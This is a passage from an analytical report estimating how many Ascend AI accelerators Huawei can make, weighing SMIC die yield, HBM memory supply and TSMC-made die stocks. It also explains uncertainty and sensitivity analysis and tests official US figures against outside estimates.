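The smuggling estimate is even weaker. Epoch AI counts the above-normal monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggled HBM to China as smuggling, and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative" and advises treating it as a scenario. At $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would buy enough HBM for only 40,000 chips. A higher price is a realistic possibility, because Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites sources who say that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay.

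Epoch AI bases its estimate of domestic memory supply on SemiAnalysis's forecasts of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC's output is a tenth of CXMT's. It notes that its projections from domestic HBM are upper limits if dies or packaging run short first.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarised Epoch AI's findings in September, and later reports suggest that 240,000 may be too high. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited a source who expected CXMT to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, within two months. Few accelerators finished in 2026 could contain memory made that late. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in November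 that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. CXMT could have supplied Huawei with an older generation, but if there was no usable domestic HBM, Epoch AI's total would fall to 1.26 million.

Epoch AI points out that its total of 1.5 million matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expected to ship. But half of its total is Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR, so the two figures aren't independent.

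### Why the earlier ceiling didn't hold

SemiAnalysis had predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026. It considered slower kinds of memory, including LPDDR (the low-power memory used in phones), but judged them unsuitable for leading language models or for serving them at large scale.

Huawei got around this limit by designing two versions of the Ascend 950 for the two stages of answering a question with a language model. The model first processes the whole question, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer piece by piece. Prefill involves a lot of calculation for each byte of data moved, so slow memory delays it less than it delays generation, which requires the chip to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. According to Epoch AI, Huawei uses plentiful, slower memory in the 950PR, which handles prefill, and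 saves scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles generation. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but moves data to and from it half as fast.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for domestic HBM has held up better than its ceiling on total output. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM is close to SemiAnalysis's 250,000 to 300,000, though the chips Epoch AI counts use 96 gigabytes each, compared with 128 for a 910C. Epoch AI also relied on SemiAnalysis's wafer forecasts, so the agreement is unsurprising. Most of the difference between the two firms' totals comes from the 950PR, and much of the rest comes from foreign HBM that Epoch AI thinks lasted into 2026.

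Epoch AI infers that the 950PR doesn't use HBM from the chip's low memory speed and from a purported photograph in which the memory appears to sit too far from the computing dies to be HBM. Huawei describes the memory, called HiBL 1.0, as its own form of HBM, and Reuters notes that the company hasn't explained where or how the memory is manufactured. If the 950PR does use HBM, which is scarce, 750,000 units would be much harder to make.

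Substitute memory also makes SMIC's yield matter more. Epoch AI's memory estimates allow for 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, counting both versions. At two dies each and a 75 percent packaging yield, they would need about 2.9 million good dies. With 143 dies on each wafer, the break-even yield is about 24 percent at 7,000 wafers a month and 8 percent at 20,000. The illustrative yield range for the 950 was 20 to 58 percent. At the lower wafer count and the lowest yield, SMIC could supply only enough dies for about 900,000 working 950s, so logic would become the binding constraint. (This illustration assumes that the 910Cs use dies Huawei already has.)

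### The yield of memory

HBM has its own yield, which its makers also keep secret. Two people told Reuters that only about 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. So when memory supply limits chip output, yield is still uncertain, but the uncertainty is about the memory factory rather than the one making the processor dies. For example, if a given level of memory production were enough for 240,000 AI chips at a 20 percent yield, it would be enough for 360,000 at 30 percent.

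The same questions arise as with SMIC's yield. Reuters defines the figure as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specifications, which could mean individual memory dies or finished stacks. The difference is large because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had an 82 percent chance of being made and bonded successfully, and failures were independent and never repaired, only about 20 percent of eight-layer stacks and 9 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work. As with packaging losses, an analyst who mistook a stack yield for a die yield and then deducted stacking losses would count those losses twice.

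Taller stacks also use more memory dies. Epoch AI assumes that 950DTs in 2026 will have 96 gigabytes in four eight-layer stacks, because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing those than twelve-layer ones. Huawei also lists a 144-gigabyte version. If Huawei made only that version, the same memory dies would be enough for 160,000 chips instead of the 240,000, even with no additional stacking losses.

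CXMT's yield could change quickly, so a figure from October 2026 could soon be as outdated as the early-2025 figures for SMIC. One of the sources told Reuters that CXMT has sent customers a second HBM3E design with changes intended to raise yield.

### Dies made by TSMC

Huawei can also make accelerators from its stock of TSMC-made dies, without using SMIC's, until that stock runs out. CSIS counts more than 2 million of these dies, enough for 1 million 910Cs, of which about 750,000 would survive packaging. SemiAnalysis puts the stock at 2.9 million dies, and CFR at nearly 3 million. These figures are consistent with CSIS's, which is a minimum, but the difference affects how much Huawei needed SMIC.

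SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend units shipped in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. If all the 2024 units were 910Bs, the two years' chips would contain about 2 million dies. Allowing for a 75 percent packaging yield, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million. A stock of 2.9 million could therefore have supplied every chip in both years, without a single die from SMIC. A stock of 2 million would have left SMIC to make about 600,000. (The calculation is an illustration. SemiAnalysis itself includes SMIC's dies in its totals and expected the TSMC stock to last until about mid-2026.)

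Accelerators built from TSMC's dies provide no evidence about SMIC's yield. If an analyst assumed that SMIC made all the dies for the 805,000 units in 2025, using 7,000 wafers a month, the implied die yield, allowing for packaging losses, would be 29 percent. That would seem to confirm the banks' figures of about 30 percent. But if TSMC had made half the dies, SMIC's yield would be 14 percent, and if TSMC had made all of them, the count would be compatible with any SMIC yield.

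TechInsights took apart multiple samples of the 910C and found TSMC dies and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). According to the hardware site Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production had since stopped.

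The chair of the House Select Committee on China (2025), John Moolenaar, cited the teardown in a letter to the commerce secretary, arguing that it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C at scale, or even at all. The teardown can't establish that much. Even if TechInsights had examined five 910Cs chosen at random and found TSMC dies in all of them, SMIC could still have supplied up to about 45 percent of the total, at the usual 95 percent confidence. (Five is an invented number.)

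The Ascend 950 should provide better evidence, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to depend much more on SMIC for it. But if memory is scarce, a count of finished 950s gives only a minimum for the number of good dies, since other good dies may be in storage until memory is available.

### Signs of which input is scarce

A buildup of unused dies would be the clearest sign of a memory shortage, and a buildup of unused HBM the clearest sign of a die shortage. Outsiders rarely see Huawei's inventory, so they have to look for less direct evidence.

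Prices offer some evidence of an HBM shortage. Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Reuters' sources. The price of the 910C rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000 yuan during the year. A shortage of any component could raise the price of a finished accelerator, so the high grey-market price of HBM is more specific evidence. The price of the 950PR also rose by about a third, even though Epoch AI thinks it contains no HBM. Ordinary memory may have become more expensive too, or customers who couldn't get other accelerators may have bought the 950PR instead.

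The behavior of companies and governments also suggests that memory limits China's AI chip output. SemiAnalysis notes that Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM during trade talks, but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. CXMT started HBM3E production despite discarding or reworking most of its output, at a time when Chinese AI chipmakers were struggling to get enough memory, according to Reuters' sources.

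Some evidence points to a shortage of dies. Moolenaar's letter cites a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. Even so, Huawei may be short of HBM while its rivals are short of wafers, so a national estimate should apply the minimum rule to each company separately.

The scarce input can also change over time. SemiAnalysis estimated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity, but CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM. If Huawei received 10 million good stacks a year, it would have enough for 2.5 million 950DTs. The break-even die yield would then be about 42 percent at 7,000 wafers a month and 15 percent at 20,000, so SMIC's yield could again determine how many accelerators Huawei finished.

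## Combining the uncertainties into one range

An analyst who has a range for each input should combine them into a single range for output by treating each one as a probability distribution, then work out which input causes most of the spread. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, gives a range that is far too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

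Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain an estimate is, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs contribute most to that uncertainty. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) says that modellers often confuse the two. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, makes each a separate step in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*. An official needs both, because the range from an uncertainty analysis doesn't show which input to investigate next.

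### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many accelerators like the Ascend 910C Huawei could make in a year. Each has two dies, and 80 dies fit on a wafer. The other four inputs are uncertain:

| Input | 90 percent interval | Central value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 20,000–50,000 | 31,600 | 2.5 |
| Allocation to AI chips | 10–50 percent | 22.4 percent | 5 |
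| Die yield | 20–40 percent | 28.3 percent | 2 |
| Packaging yield | 70–90 percent | 79.4 percent | 1.29 |

The ranges loosely follow published estimates for SMIC in 2025, but they and all the results calculated from them below are illustrative. A 90 percent interval means the analyst sees a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the range and a 5 percent chance that it is above.

The central values are geometric means, which are the square root of the low end times the high end. For die yield, 28.3 percent is 1.41 times the low end, and the high end is 1.41 times 28.3 percent. Multiplying the central values gives:

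31,600 × 12 × 0.224 × 80 × 0.283 × 0.794 ÷ 2 ≈ 760,000 chips a year

### Why the calculation uses logarithms

Output is estimated by multiplying inputs such as yield and allocation, so errors in those inputs multiply too. If the true yield is twice the analyst's guess and the true allocation is half the guess, the two errors cancel. They look unequal in percentage points, because doubling 20 percent adds 20 points and halving it removes 10. On a logarithmic scale, they are the same size in opposite directions, and multiplying the inputs becomes adding their logarithms.

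Logarithms can also divide a large ratio among its causes. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei could with Chinese-made HBM alone. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. On a logarithmic scale, memory supply accounts for about 81 percent of the gap. Epoch AI expects the two factors to be 11 and 9 by 2028, which would make them almost equally important.

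Uncertainties combine differently from known factors, because independent errors often partly cancel. Statisticians measure spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of independent quantities add up. If every input follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve, the same is true of the squares of the log-ranges. A log-range is the natural logarithm of the high end divided by the low end. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the rule in this form:

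R = exp(√[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …])

Each r is an input's high end divided by its low end, and R is the same ratio for output. The calculation is short enough to do by hand. *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) makes this point about risk assessments, which often multiply uncertain quantities, and gives formulas that need only a desk calculator.

| Input | Log-range | Squared | Share of variance |
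|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation to AI chips | 1.61 | 2.59 | 65 percent |
| Wafers per month | 0.92 | 0.84 | 21 percent |
| Die yield | 0.69 | 0.48 | 12 percent |
| Packaging yield | 0.25 | 0.06 | 2 percent |
| Total | | 3.97 | 100 percent |

The square root of 3.97 is 1.99, and exp(1.99) is about 7.3, so the high end for output is 7.3 times the low end. The central estimate is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, so the analyst divides it by the square root of 7.3, which is 2.7, to get the low end and multiplies it by 2.7 to get the high end. The 90 percent range is about 280,000 to 2.1 million chips a year.

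The rule is exact only if the inputs are lognormal, and nobody knows the true shape of the uncertainty about SMIC. But the product of many independent inputs tends towards a lognormal distribution even if the inputs themselves are not lognormal. *Lognormal Distribution*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, explains that this happens because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. The approximation is rough here because there are only four inputs and one of them dominates.

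### What knowing the yield would achieve

A twofold disagreement about yield still means a twofold disagreement about output. Yield accounts for only 12 percent of the variance because the analyst is even less sure about allocation, where the high end is five times the low end. Allocation's log-range is 2.3 times as large as yield's, and variance scales with the square of the log-range, so allocation's share of the variance is 5.4 times as large.

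The next table shows how much the range would narrow if the analyst knew that one input exactly equaled its central value.

| Input learned exactly | 90 percent range for output |
|---|---|
| None | 280,000–2.1 million |
| Packaging yield | 280,000–2.0 million |
| Die yield | 300,000–1.9 million |
| Wafers per month | 310,000–1.8 million |
| Allocation to AI chips | 420,000–1.4 million |

A perfect source inside SMIC's test laboratory would therefore narrow the range only slightly, but could shift it up or down. If the yield were 20 percent, the range would be about 210,000 to 1.4 million, and if it were 40 percent, about 420,000 to 2.7 million. In either case, the high end would be about 6.5 times the low end.

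According to Saltelli and colleagues, an analyst can use such a ranking to research the inputs that cause the most uncertainty and set a single value for those that hardly matter. Here it would be reasonable to set packaging yield at about 80 percent and research allocation instead.

### When yield becomes the main uncertainty

These shares reflect what the analyst knows, so they change with the evidence. Suppose SMIC started making a new AI die and nobody had reported its yield. A reasonable range might be 5 to 50 percent. The high end would be ten times the low end, so yield's squared log-range would rise from 0.48 to 5.30.

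| Yield range | Yield's share of variance | 90 percent range for output |
|---|---|---|
| 20–40 percent | 12 percent | 280,000–2.1 million |
| 15–40 percent | 22 percent | 230,000–1.9 million |
| 5–50 percent | 60 percent | 100,000–1.9 million |

With the widest of these yield ranges, learning the yield would narrow the output range more than learning any other input would. The ratio of the high end to the low end for output would fall from 19 to 6.5. Yield becomes the largest source of uncertainty when its own ratio is above five, which is the ratio for allocation.

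Better evidence about the other inputs also raises yield's share of the uncertainty. Suppose the analyst learned that SMIC processes 30,000 to 45,000 wafers a month and uses 20 to 30 percent of them for AI chips. If the yield estimate stayed at 20 to 40 percent, yield would account for 55 percent of the uncertainty, though the total range would be much narrower.

An analyst can sometimes avoid the allocation problem by estimating AI wafers directly. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 wafers a month for 2025 and SemiAnalysis's maximum of 20,000 differ by a factor of 2.9, whereas the worked example's ranges for total wafers and allocation together span a factor of 6.4. The two published figures describe different years and don't make a 90 percent interval, but treating them as one would make yield's share 29 percent and give an output range of about 670,000 to 2.4 million.

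### Inputs that rise and fall together

The rule assumes that learning one input would reveal nothing about the others. That is doubtful for wafer counts and yield, because factories improve their yield as they process more wafers, and a shortage of tools can reduce both. If the two are positively correlated, errors in their estimates tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel less often and the combined range widens.

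To allow for this, the analyst adds another term to the sum of squares:

2 × ρ × ln(r for wafers) × ln(r for yield)

The correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and applies to the logarithms of the inputs. With a correlation of 0.5, the extra term is 0.64 and the range becomes about 260,000 to 2.2 million. A correlation of 1 widens the range to about 240,000 to 2.4 million. The effect is modest because allocation, which the example still treats as independent, still contributes most of the uncertainty.

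Correlation has a larger effect on the value of knowing the yield. At a correlation of 0.5, learning the yield would remove 29 percent of the variance instead of 12 percent, because a high yield would also be evidence that SMIC was processing many wafers. A table of variance shares that ignores correlation can therefore understate the value of knowing the yield.

Yield and allocation may also be correlated, either positively or negatively. If SMIC gives Ascend more wafers when yields improve, the correlation is positive. A correlation of 0.5 would widen the range to about 250,000–2.4 million. If Huawei wants a fixed number of chips and orders fewer wafers as yields improve, the correlation is negative. A correlation of −0.5 would narrow the range to about 330,000–1.8 million.

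These correlations are guesses, since nobody outside SMIC has the data to measure them. Leaving them out is also a guess, because it treats them all as zero. GAO's *Survey of Step 9*, a checklist for auditors, asks whether cost estimators have accounted for correlation between the parts of an estimate. An analyst of chip output could do so by reporting the range with and without correlation.

### Adding a limit on memory

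The calculation so far covers only the accelerators that SMIC's dies could supply, but scarce memory can keep output below that number.

The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's memory-limited forecast for 2026 is 275,000 accelerators. If memory supply capped output at that number, SMIC would make too few dies to reach it only about 5 percent of the time in the worked example. In the other 95 percent, output would be 275,000 regardless of yield.

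Under this limit, doubling the yield from 20 to 40 percent would raise average output only from about 268,000 to about 275,000. Without the limit, the same change would double average output.

The memory limit also reduces the 90 percent range to a single number, 275,000, because even the low end of the range for dies, about 280,000, is above the limit. This result is falsely precise, since the limit is itself a forecast. The analyst should give memory its own range. With SemiAnalysis's figures, the result would then be roughly 250,000 to 300,000, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from memory.

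The result depends heavily on where the limit lies:

| Accelerators the memory could fill | Chance that dies run out first |
|---|---|
| 275,000 | 5 percent |
| 500,000 | 24 percent |
| 1 million | 67 percent |

Huawei has since found ways around the limit that SemiAnalysis forecast, so yield may now matter a great deal. An analyst who kept using 275,000 would conclude that it hardly matters.

### Choosing a method

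Adding the squares of the uncertainties works only when the inputs are multiplied together, so the analyst needs another method once the calculation includes a memory limit.

The simplest is to vary one input at a time and leave the rest at their central values. In the worked example, before adding the memory limit, this gives:

| Input varied | Output at low end | Output at high end |
|---|---|---|
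| Allocation to AI chips | 340,000 | 1.7 million |
| Wafers per month | 480,000 | 1.2 million |
| Die yield | 540,000 | 1.1 million |
| Packaging yield | 670,000 | 860,000 |

These results are easy to explain, and they rank the inputs correctly. But no row shows the full uncertainty, because the method varies one input at a time and never combines a low allocation with a low yield. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), from the European Commission's research centre, describes this method as the most popular in published work. It shows geometrically how much the method misses, and offers the proof as a possibly definitive argument against it.

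Saltelli and colleagues represent every possible combination of three inputs, each varying between two limits, as a point in a cube. Varying one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within a sphere that touches the faces and fills about half the cube. The equivalent sphere fills 31 percent of the space with the four inputs in the worked example, and a quarter of one percent with ten.

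The gap does little harm when a model is linear, and a chain of multiplications is linear in its logarithms, so the ranking above is correct. The memory limit makes the model nonlinear. The lowest result in the table is about 340,000 accelerators, so with memory for only 275,000, every one-at-a-time test would return 275,000. The analyst would conclude that dies never run out before memory, when they do about 5 percent of the time.

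Monte Carlo simulation can handle the limit. It draws random values for the inputs many times and runs the model for each draw. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the international organisation for legal metrology (OIML), recommends the method when a simple approximation fails or the result is markedly lopsided.

For the worked example, a computer would draw one value for each of the four inputs, calculate how many accelerators the dies could fill, and record the smaller of that number and the memory limit. One draw might be 27,000 wafers a month, 35 percent allocation, 24 percent die yield and 82 percent packaging yield. These values give about 890,000 accelerators, so the computer would record the memory limit of 275,000. Another draw might be 22,000 wafers a month, 12 percent allocation, 25 percent die yield and 78 percent packaging yield. These give about 247,000 accelerators,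 which is below the limit, so the computer would record that number.

After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results and takes the 500th and 9,500th as the ends of the 90 percent range. With that many draws, the random error in the estimated 5 percent chance of a die shortage would be within about half a percentage point. More draws would reduce this error, but they can't correct a badly chosen input range.

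Simulation also lets the analyst choose other distributions for the inputs. A lognormal distribution gives allocation about a one in a thousand chance of exceeding 100 percent, an impossible value. The analyst could instead set hard limits on each range and treat every value between them as equally likely, as Du and colleagues do for defect density. Yield's share of the variance on the logarithmic scale would rise only from 12 to 13 percent. But the geometric mean of output would rise from 760,000 to about 1.05 million, because half of the allocation values would be above 30 percent. The choice of distribution can therefore matter more to the central estimate than to the ranking of inputs.

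OIML says analysts should assign a joint distribution to inputs that aren't independent. The computer would then tend to draw a high yield when it draws a high wafer count.

A simulation produces a range but doesn't by itself show which input is responsible for it. For that, Saltelli and colleagues recommend global methods, which move all the inputs together. One of these is the first-order index:

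index for an input = variance of the average output as that input changes ÷ total variance of output

To find the index for yield, the analyst fixes the yield at one value, averages output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many yields. If the average changes a lot from one yield to another, the index is high. The index is the share of the variance that the analyst could expect to remove by learning the yield.

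The shares of 65, 21, 12 and 2 percent in the worked example are first-order indices for the logarithm of output, which is why they add up to 100 percent. For the number of chips itself, the shares would be about 61, 18, 10 and 1 percent. The remaining 9 percent or so comes from interactions, where the combined effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, doubling either the wafers or the yield adds 100 percent to output, but doubling both adds 300 percent.

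The hand calculation is enough for a quick estimate that only multiplies its inputs. An estimate with a memory limit, changing capacity or several products needs a simulation. It also needs first-order sensitivity indices if someone has to decide what to investigate. One-at-a-time tests are still useful for explaining the model to an official.

### Mistakes in stating the range

Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together is probably the most tempting mistake. In the worked example, this gives a range of about 134,000 to 4.3 million chips a year. The high end is 32 times the low end, compared with 7.3 times when the analyst combines the ranges properly. If the four inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are below their low ends is one in 160,000. Output could also fall below 134,000 in other ways, such as through an extremely low allocation alone, but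 the range would still contain the true figure about 99.6 percent of the time. Calling it a 90 percent range would greatly overstate the uncertainty.

The error from stacking grows with the number of inputs and the width of their ranges. The Effective Altruism Forum post gives the example of three independent inputs whose high ends are each 100 times their low ends. Stacking them gives an uncertainty of a factor of a million, while the correct factor is about 2,900. Stacking would be right only if the inputs were perfectly or almost perfectly correlated.

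Using the arithmetic midpoint of each range causes a less obvious error. Midpoints of 35,000 wafers, 30 percent allocation, 30 percent die yield and 80 percent packaging yield give 1.2 million chips, but the lognormal model gives only a 22 percent chance of output that high. GAO's checklist calls for estimators to state the probability attached to their point estimate, which would expose this problem.

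The central result in the worked example is 761,976, but reporting all six digits would be false precision when the range is 280,000 to 2.1 million. OIML says that one or two significant digits are usually enough for stating uncertainty, and that the estimate should be rounded to match. Even "about 760,000" implies more precision than the range supports, and "somewhat under a million" might be more accurate.

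Precise-looking inputs can cause the same problem. GAO's *Conduct Risk And Uncertainty Analysis* warns against basing risk data on arbitrary percentages. An analyst who put "plus or minus 10 percent" on every input would get a neat range not based on the evidence about SMIC.

Saltelli and colleagues, citing the economist Edward Leamer, suggest that some modellers avoid thorough methods because they produce inconveniently wide ranges, which can also tempt people to adjust their inputs. In the worked example, an analyst could narrow the allocation range from 10–50 percent to 20–25 percent without changing its geometric mean. The central estimate would stay at 760,000, but the range would shrink to about 420,000 to 1.4 million. An official who saw only the result could not tell that the narrower range came from an assumption.

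Symmetric error bars are also wrong, because output can't fall below zero but can be several times the central estimate. Its distribution therefore has a long tail on the high side. ecoinvent, which maintains a database for environmental assessments, explains that in a lognormal distribution the most likely value is below the median and the mean is above it. In the worked example, the most likely value is about 530,000, the median 760,000 and the mean 920,000, so two analysts using the same model could report "best estimates" almost 400,000 apart if one chose the most likely value and the other the mean.

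The 90 percent range is 760,000 chips divided or multiplied by 2.7, or about 280,000 to 2.1 million. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Reducing Uncertainty in LCI* explains that the ends of the range for a lognormal quantity come from dividing and multiplying. Symmetric 90 percent error bars around the mean would run from about minus 90,000 to 1.9 million chips, and the number of chips cannot be negative.

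Two correct 90 percent ranges can differ. The range of 280,000 to 2.1 million leaves a 5 percent chance on each side. OIML also allows the shortest range that contains the required probability, which here is about 165,000 to 1.7 million. An official comparing estimates from two agencies should check which kind each used, because the low ends differ by more than 100,000 chips even if the agencies agree completely about SMIC.

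## Testing the official US figures for Huawei

US officials have given two figures for Huawei's AI chip output, neither with a range. In June 2025 they told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Six months later, Bloomberg reported that officials expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" in 2026. An analyst can work backwards from each figure through the output formula to see what it implies about wafers, allocation and yield.

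### What officials told Congress in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the first number. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), he estimated that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones. He can't really have been including phone chips. At a 50 percent yield, 200,000 processors the size of the Kirin 9020 would take about 870 wafers, which SMIC could process in less than two days at 20,000 wafers a month. (This calculation, and those below that start from the official figures, are illustrations.)

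Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained the number on 12 June at a House subcommittee hearing on his bureau's budget (listed in the official record as the House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). Bill Huizenga, the subcommittee's chairman, asked whether Lutnick's figure was the government's formal position, and whether it covered Huawei's AI chips or all Chinese ones. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* gives the fullest account of the exchange.

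According to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, Kessler answered that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000". He expected companies in China to receive most of those chips, and perhaps all of them.

Kessler's answer narrowed Lutnick's claim from China's advanced chips to Huawei's Ascend line, and changed the figure from an estimate ("about 200,000") to a ceiling ("at or below"). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) soon presented it as an estimate again, reporting that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000".

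Ami Bera, another member of the subcommittee, called it "a surprisingly small number" and asked how China was closing the gap. Kessler had already warned against "a false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly. Zafar reports no questions about yield, wafer counts or where Huawei's dies came from.

### Outside estimates for the same year

Outside estimates for 2025 were several times higher. Before Lutnick spoke, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs that year to customers including state telecoms firms and ByteDance, as TrendForce pointed out. The bank Mizuho expected more than 700,000 units, according to Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units of its Ascend 910*.

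| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | At or below 200,000 | Ascend production capacity |
| *Wall Street Journal*, via TrendForce | More than 800,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs delivered |
| Mizuho, via Wccftech | More than 700,000 | Ascend 910-series units |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Ascend units with dies from TSMC or SMIC |
| Nvidia, via The Wire China | 1 million | Huawei AI chips sold |
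| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascend units produced |

SemiAnalysis called the official number "significantly off the mark".

Three of the outside figures are almost identical, but they may not be independent. The *Journal* published its number first, and the others may have taken it into account. Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's figures in other parts of its work on Huawei. The Wire China describes 800,000 as at the high end of several estimates.

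Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips. SemiAnalysis made its forecast in September 2025, with almost four months of the year left, and Epoch AI's figure, published in 2026, is also an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that chip companies don't consistently disclose exact sales, and it gives 90 percent confidence intervals where it can. Still, Kessler's ceiling could cover every Ascend chip only if the estimates near 800,000 were at least four times the true number.

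### Explanations that don't close the gap

A difference in years can't be responsible, because all of these figures are for 2025.

The puzzle is worse because capacity is an upper limit on production, so a capacity of 200,000 should mean fewer than 200,000 finished chips. Huawei could ship more than 200,000 only by using parts it already had or had bought elsewhere.

Confusion between dies and finished chips doesn't explain the gap either. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both count finished accelerators. If Kessler did too, the figures are already comparable. If he was counting dies, 200,000 would be enough for only 100,000 910Cs, which use two dies each, and the gap would grow. Kessler referred to the whole Ascend line, but even if he meant only the 910C, SemiAnalysis's figure for that chip is 653,000, more than three times his limit.

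### Counting only dies made in China

The gap could close almost completely if Kessler left out accelerators with TSMC-made dies. If all 507,000 Ascend units in SemiAnalysis's count for 2024 were single-die 910Bs made with TSMC dies, and a quarter of packages failed, Huawei would have used about 680,000 dies that year. A stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies would then have had 2.2 million left, enough for about 830,000 working 910Cs in 2025. If the stock was 2 million, CSIS's minimum, the remainder would have been enough for about 500,000.

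Anyone who knew about the stockpile and counted accelerators from every source should therefore have estimated well above 200,000. Some officials knew about the stockpile, because CSIS got its die count from them. They may not have prepared Kessler's figure, but CSIS had published the count three months before the hearing.

Readers of Wccftech's headlines could easily miss the distinction. *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reported on the CSIS study, in which the 750,000 figure referred to chips with TSMC dies. The site's headline for Zafar's article about Kessler is nearly the same, but with 200,000 instead of 750,000. A reader who saw both might have thought that Huawei's production capacity had fallen sharply.

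Huizenga said at a later hearing that Huawei had smuggled enough TSMC components in 2024 to make the equivalent of 1.5 million of its most advanced AI chips (*South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*). That is more than seven times the ceiling Kessler had given him. If both figures are right, the simplest explanation is that Kessler's excludes those components.

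SMIC's implied output is also about right. If TSMC supplied only 2 million dies, SMIC would have made about 600,000 of the dies needed to reach SemiAnalysis's 2024 and 2025 totals, enough for 225,000 working 910Cs over the two years. If TSMC supplied more, SMIC would have made fewer. This assumes that Huawei had used up its TSMC dies by the end of 2025. For every 100,000 left over, SMIC would have made another 100,000, enough for about 37,500 more 910Cs.

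SemiAnalysis would reject this explanation, because it thinks SMIC alone could exceed the official figure. It expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though it thought many of the dies would have to wait for memory. That comes to about 2.5 million good dies, which at a 20 percent yield would take 13,000 wafers a month, or 65 percent of the 20,000 that CSIS reported in March.

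There are reasons to doubt such a high figure. Added to the TSMC stockpile, it would have left Huawei with about 2.8 million unused dies at the end of 2025. Yet the reported plan for 2026 was for at most 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, including some from inventory, though a memory shortage could also explain the low number. The TSMC dies in the 910Cs that TechInsights took apart are another reason for doubt, but Huawei could have been using its older stock first.

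Kessler's phrase "production capacity" suggests he meant what Chinese factories could make, but his remark about where the chips would be delivered sounds more like a forecast of shipments. Unless the true number was far below his ceiling, he also can't have meant chips made entirely from Chinese parts, because Epoch AI says that even at the start of 2026 CXMT made too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips.

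On balance, the evidence suggests that the official figure covered only Chinese-made dies. Officials could also have underestimated Huawei. Lutnick presented the figure as evidence that export controls were working, and an official who wants to show that has a reason to prefer a low estimate, but this motive isn't evidence that anyone adjusted the figure.

### What 200,000 implies about yield and allocation

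If the ceiling did cover only SMIC's dies, it should say something about how SMIC was using its wafers. The output formula can be rearranged to put the two least certain inputs on one side:

allocation × die yield = chips per year × dies per package ÷ (wafers per month × 12 × gross dies per wafer × packaging yield)

With 20,000 wafers a month, 80 gross dies per wafer and a 75 percent packaging yield, an output of 200,000 910Cs implies that allocation multiplied by die yield is 2.8 percent. The official figure fixes only this product, so any pair of values in this table would produce 200,000 chips.

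| Die yield | Share of SMIC's wafers used for Ascend | Ascend wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
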